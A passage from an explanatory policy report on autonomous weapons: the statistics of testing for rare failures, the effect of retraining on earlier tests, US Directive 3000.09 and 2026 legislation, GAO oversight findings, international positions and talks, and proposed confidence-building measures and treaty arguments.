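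After 100 clean trials, the battery might therefore still fire at 3 in every 100 friendly aircraft. Showing that it would fire at fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If it makes one mistake, the test needs about 47,000 trials.

A good weapon can easily fail such a test. This table gives the chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a mistake:

| True rate of mistakes | Chance of a clean record |
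|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

A battery twice as safe as the standard requires would fail the test almost four times in five. Officials in a hurry may prefer a shorter test, which is much easier to pass. A battery that makes a mistake once in every 1,000 trials has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a mistake.

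Live firing cannot supply these numbers, because a modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and 30,000 shots would cost $120 billion. Engineers can instead replay recorded radar data through the software at little cost. But if they make 30,000 runs from 300 recordings by slightly changing the speeds and angles, the runs are not independent. At worst, they provide little more evidence than 300 trials would, which is enough to show only that the rate is below 1 in 100.

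The result also holds only for the mix of conditions tested. Suppose testers measure one mistake in 10,000 under familiar conditions, but the battery makes one in 20 under a new kind of jamming. If the jamming affects 1 per cent of encounters, the overall rate is about 6 in 10,000. If the enemy notices the weakness and jams 20 per cent of encounters, the rate rises to about 1 in 100, a hundred times what the testers measured.

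Testers who play the enemy might find this weakness, as the Marines did when they sneaked past DARPA's robot. More trials under familiar conditions would not reveal it. Because these testers choose hard cases, their results don't give a failure rate. But a commander may learn more from one trick that works every time than from 30,000 trials without a failure.

### Why retraining reopens the question

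Retraining a recognition model changes the numerical weights behind all its answers, including the ones it already got right. If engineers add pictures of vehicles in snow, the model may improve in winter but start to confuse tractors with rocket launchers in summer. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. The 30,000 clean trials tested the earlier version of the model, which the army no longer uses.

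Engineers should rerun the old tests because this catches many lost skills. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes the same tests, each pass is weaker evidence that the model is reliable. New trials avoid this problem, but an army that updates its model every month would need about 1,000 of them a day to support its claim of fewer than 1 mistake in 10,000.

If a small separate program enforces a drone's geofence and time limit, earlier tests of that program still count after engineers update the drone's AI model, as long as they leave the program unchanged. This is a good reason to keep such limits outside the model.

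Someone also has to decide which changes are large enough to need new tests. In Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, the exemption from repeat safety reviews depends on that decision. Officials may not know whether retraining a model has created new risk until they test it.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It sets conditions instead:

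- The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts.
- It must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator.
- Its designers must reduce both the probability of failures and their consequences.
- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

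Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces field it. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the revision added a working group to support these reviews. The deputy secretary of defence can waive a review when the military need is urgent.

The limits on time and area address a drone that strays or keeps fighting after losing its link. The requirement for "appropriate" human judgment is much vaguer. American diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and its use, and does not have to mean manual control. A commander who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes over an empty sea could therefore satisfy the directive without approving individual shots.

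Several failures described earlier fall partly or wholly outside the directive. It exempts supervised defences that protect bases and ships, such as the Patriot system that killed three friendly airmen in 2003, from the senior review, but still requires them to be tested. It also excludes cyber weapons, where a very fast exchange of automated attacks is most likely, and it was not written for planning agents that recommend targets to an officer.

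Rivals can read the directive but can't check whether the Pentagon follows it, because the test data and the reviews are mostly secret.

### The overdue revision

The memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to the text published by the White House. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version and outsiders cannot tell what the update changes. A classified annex to the memorandum was also due on 3 September, so some rules may have changed in secret.

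Tan had argued in July for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling it. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might provoke such accidents by deceiving a poorly tested American weapon on an ally's territory, so that the ally restricts or withdraws American access to its bases. The enemy would gain more from the political damage than from the strike itself.

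The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this definition would require testers to look well beyond the conditions in the weapon's specification. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods for national-security AI within 120 days, but let the agencies decide whether to publish them.

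### The Senate's attempt to write the rules into law

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June as part of the 2027 defence bill. The text would write the existing review process into law, so that changing it would require Congress rather than just a signature on a directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to follow it, and intervene or end its operation. Each system would also need fail-safes that let operators take manual control, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

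These requirements would help with different failures. An intervention control helps a crew that notices a mistake in time, but jamming can defeat it unless the weapon also stops by itself. Records of target selection would have let an investigator trace the "confirmed threat" in the earlier example back to one doubtful radar reading. The finding would come too late to save that drone, but it could prevent the loss of another.

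The text would also set up a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be its most useful provision, because no single unit sees enough rare errors to recognise a pattern. If fifty units each reported one odd identification, the reports could reveal a fault in all their systems. The repository would depend on honest reports, and crews who expect punishment will hide their near misses.

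The committee's text bans using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text does not detail what human judgment would look like. The committee's text describes the controls a weapon must have more precisely than what an officer must know before using the weapon.

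According to Breaking Defense (2026), the committee's bill also directs the Pentagon to prepare for using AI agents "at scale and speed".

The bill then stalled in the Senate, which voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, and had not taken the bill up again by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. According to Liang's description of the committee text, the House bill would require the Pentagon to take many of the same issues into account when updating its directive, but would leave it more freedom over the details.

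Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise after Thanksgiving. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse. The autonomy rules could then return quickly, because Democrats won the Senate in November and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill the Senate text is based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

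### Ten projects and a smaller test office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a rare look at how the Pentagon applies its own principles on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, whose software identifies targets, processes surveillance and supports tactical decisions, among other tasks. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives these results:

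| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The first answer is partly good news, since a team has to look for risks to find them. The third is more worrying because, if errors are too rare to appear in tests, monitoring in service is the main way to discover them. GAO's director for the review, Alissa Czyz, noted that some projects were at an early stage and that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The tenets come from a memo and are not binding. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common these gaps are.

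The office that should help such teams had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the Pentagon's 64 planned efforts on responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the office's staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

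The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut funding for its independent operational test office by two-thirds, Liang reports. The Senate text makes that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies and rarely fail. With a third of its former budget, the office would struggle to pay for even a few thousand realistic trials. The armed services could do more testing themselves, but they also want the weapons, and Congress created an independent office in 1983 because of that conflict of interest.

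### What other governments have promised

Few governments publish rules as detailed as the American directive. These are the public positions of four others:

| Country | Stated position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| China | Would ban a narrow class of lethal weapons that act without any human control, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and evolve by themselves | A weapon with a working off switch falls outside the class |
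| Russia | People must stay responsible, but existing law is enough and each state should choose its own form of control | Almost any design, if a commander accepts responsibility |
| United Kingdom | Opposes weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" | How much involvement a given context needs |
| Israel | Existing law is enough, and people should exercise appropriate judgment | Detailed rules for autonomous weapons, which it has not published |

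The British and American wording is similar, and both leave officials to judge each weapon. China's position would allow nearly every weapon in this report, since someone can in principle stop most of them, although its ban makes it sound the strictest. None of the four positions gives rivals a way to verify compliance.

### A Coruña and Geneva

Governments have tried to agree on common principles in a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration with 20 principles covering human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The United States and China did not sign, though the United States was among about 60 countries that had backed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

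The declaration is not binding and has no inspectors. It could still give a small army without its own testing rules a model to copy. It does little about an exchange between American and Chinese weapons, because neither government accepted it.

Talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that also covers landmines. In November 2026 its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, and the group will also make a recommendation on that, Anews reports.

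UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the conference's outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered treaty negotiations. The Red Cross committee wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

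The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, so there is enough support to do this. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably start without them too.

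### Human control of nuclear launches

Pledges about nuclear weapons have gone further, perhaps because governments give up little by making them. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparable joint pledge.

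Such a pledge rules out software that launches missiles by itself, but a president could still launch because of a false alarm. Perimeter could also satisfy the pledge, because duty officers take the last step in Hoffman's description of the system. A pledge that covered early warning would address a more likely failure. It could, for example, require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone treats an AI's warning as real. The British, French and American wording comes closer because it also covers actions that inform a decision.

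Rivals cannot verify any of these pledges without access to each other's most secret command systems. The pledges may still be credible, since few leaders want to hand this decision to a machine. A government that shared the fears behind Perimeter would be more tempted to do so.

### Rules that a rival can observe

Some agreements regulate conduct that the other side can observe. The standard precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and to use agreed signals. Officers from both navies met every year to review incidents, even when relations worsened in the early 1980s. Incidents became less frequent, although better relations in the 1970s probably helped.

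In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, along with other confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce mistrust without limiting the number of weapons. The table applies two tests to five such measures.

| Measure | Failure it could prevent | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distances and agreed signals for drones and uncrewed ships | Software treats a harmless turn as an attack | Most breaches, by radar and video |
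| No-go areas around nuclear forces | A conventional attack damages nuclear warning or command systems | Intrusions, but not the software's settings |
| A light or radio signal that marks autonomous mode | A crew expects human restraint from a machine | Whether the signal is on, but not whether it is accurate |
| Shared testing methods | A rival fields badly tested software | The methods, but not whether anyone followed them |
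| Prompt notice of accidents | Retaliation for an attack nobody ordered | Whether the notice came, but not whether it is true |

An incidents agreement for autonomous systems would need more exact rules than the 1972 agreement. A captain can interpret "keep well clear", but engineers have to program a distance in metres, and both sides have to know it. The two sides would also need to agree on what a drone does when it loses its link near the other side's ships. A known response, such as climbing and turning away, would be easier to recognise as harmless. But an enemy could exploit this by having an attacking drone imitate the response until the last moment.

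India and Pakistan already have something like the no-go areas. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. The agreement covers reactors and sites that hold nuclear material, but not military headquarters such as the one near Nur Khan airbase. Adding command posts would protect the sites that matter most in a crisis. But it would also tell an enemy where they are, so governments would probably list only the ones the enemy already knows about.

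The value of a communication channel depends on whether both sides use it. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, but China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. When an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, the two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to warn Pakistan immediately. If an agreement set a deadline for communicating, such as one hour, a side that stayed silent would at least be violating the agreement.

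Even a government that calls promptly could lie about an accident. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way for armies to make their records harder to falsify. Each weapon would store the sensor data and the operator's commands for every attack in a file. The army would use a mathematical function to turn the file into a short code, then give the code to an international body while keeping the file secret. If a dispute arose, inspectors could ask for the file and recalculate the code, which would be different if even one command had been changed.

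This would show that nobody altered the record after handing over the code, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. An army might also never submit a code for an attack it wanted to hide. After an accident, though, a government that wants to avoid retaliation has a strong reason to produce a convincing record quickly.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters of a binding treaty start with the problem of accountability. The laws of war apply to people, and a court may be unable to convict a commander who neither intended nor foresaw what a weapon would do. Limits on the weapon itself would apply before anyone died. The Red Cross's proposed limits on targets, duration and area would also reduce several of the failures described in earlier sections, whether or not the legal arguments hold.

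Supporters of a treaty add that a ban can work without perfect verification. In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined. The mine ban led its members to destroy some 55 million stored mines, and for years even some governments outside it bought and used fewer. A treaty could similarly discourage companies from selling weapons that find and attack people without supervision. Suitable computer boards cost about $100, so supporters fear that it will soon be too late for a ban.

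Opponents of a ban reply that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so an army can't legally use a weapon if it can't predict whom the weapon will hit. They worry that a broad ban would also prohibit automatic defences that protect crews from missiles, or future weapons that recognise an ambulance more reliably than an exhausted soldier. Negotiators could exempt defences, but an army can use the same drone to defend a trench or attack one.

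Their other main argument is that rivals could cheat. If changing a software setting turns a permitted weapon into a banned one, an honest army could give up an advantage that its enemy secretly keeps. Countries may also break or leave agreements when they are at war or fear an attack. In the 1930s the United States and Japan accepted a rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first bringing the passengers and crew to safety. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. More recently, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine ban because they feared a Russian invasion.

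Both sides' examples fit a pattern in which states are more likely to keep a ban when it takes away little military advantage. The submarine rule took away surprise, the submarine's main advantage, while blinding lasers offered armies little that ordinary weapons didn't. If the pattern holds, a ban on drones that choose their own targets will be very hard to keep in a long war, because a drone that depends on its operator may never reach its target if its signal is jammed. Governments would give up much less by keeping armed drones away from each other's nuclear command posts, and the other side's radar could detect most violations.
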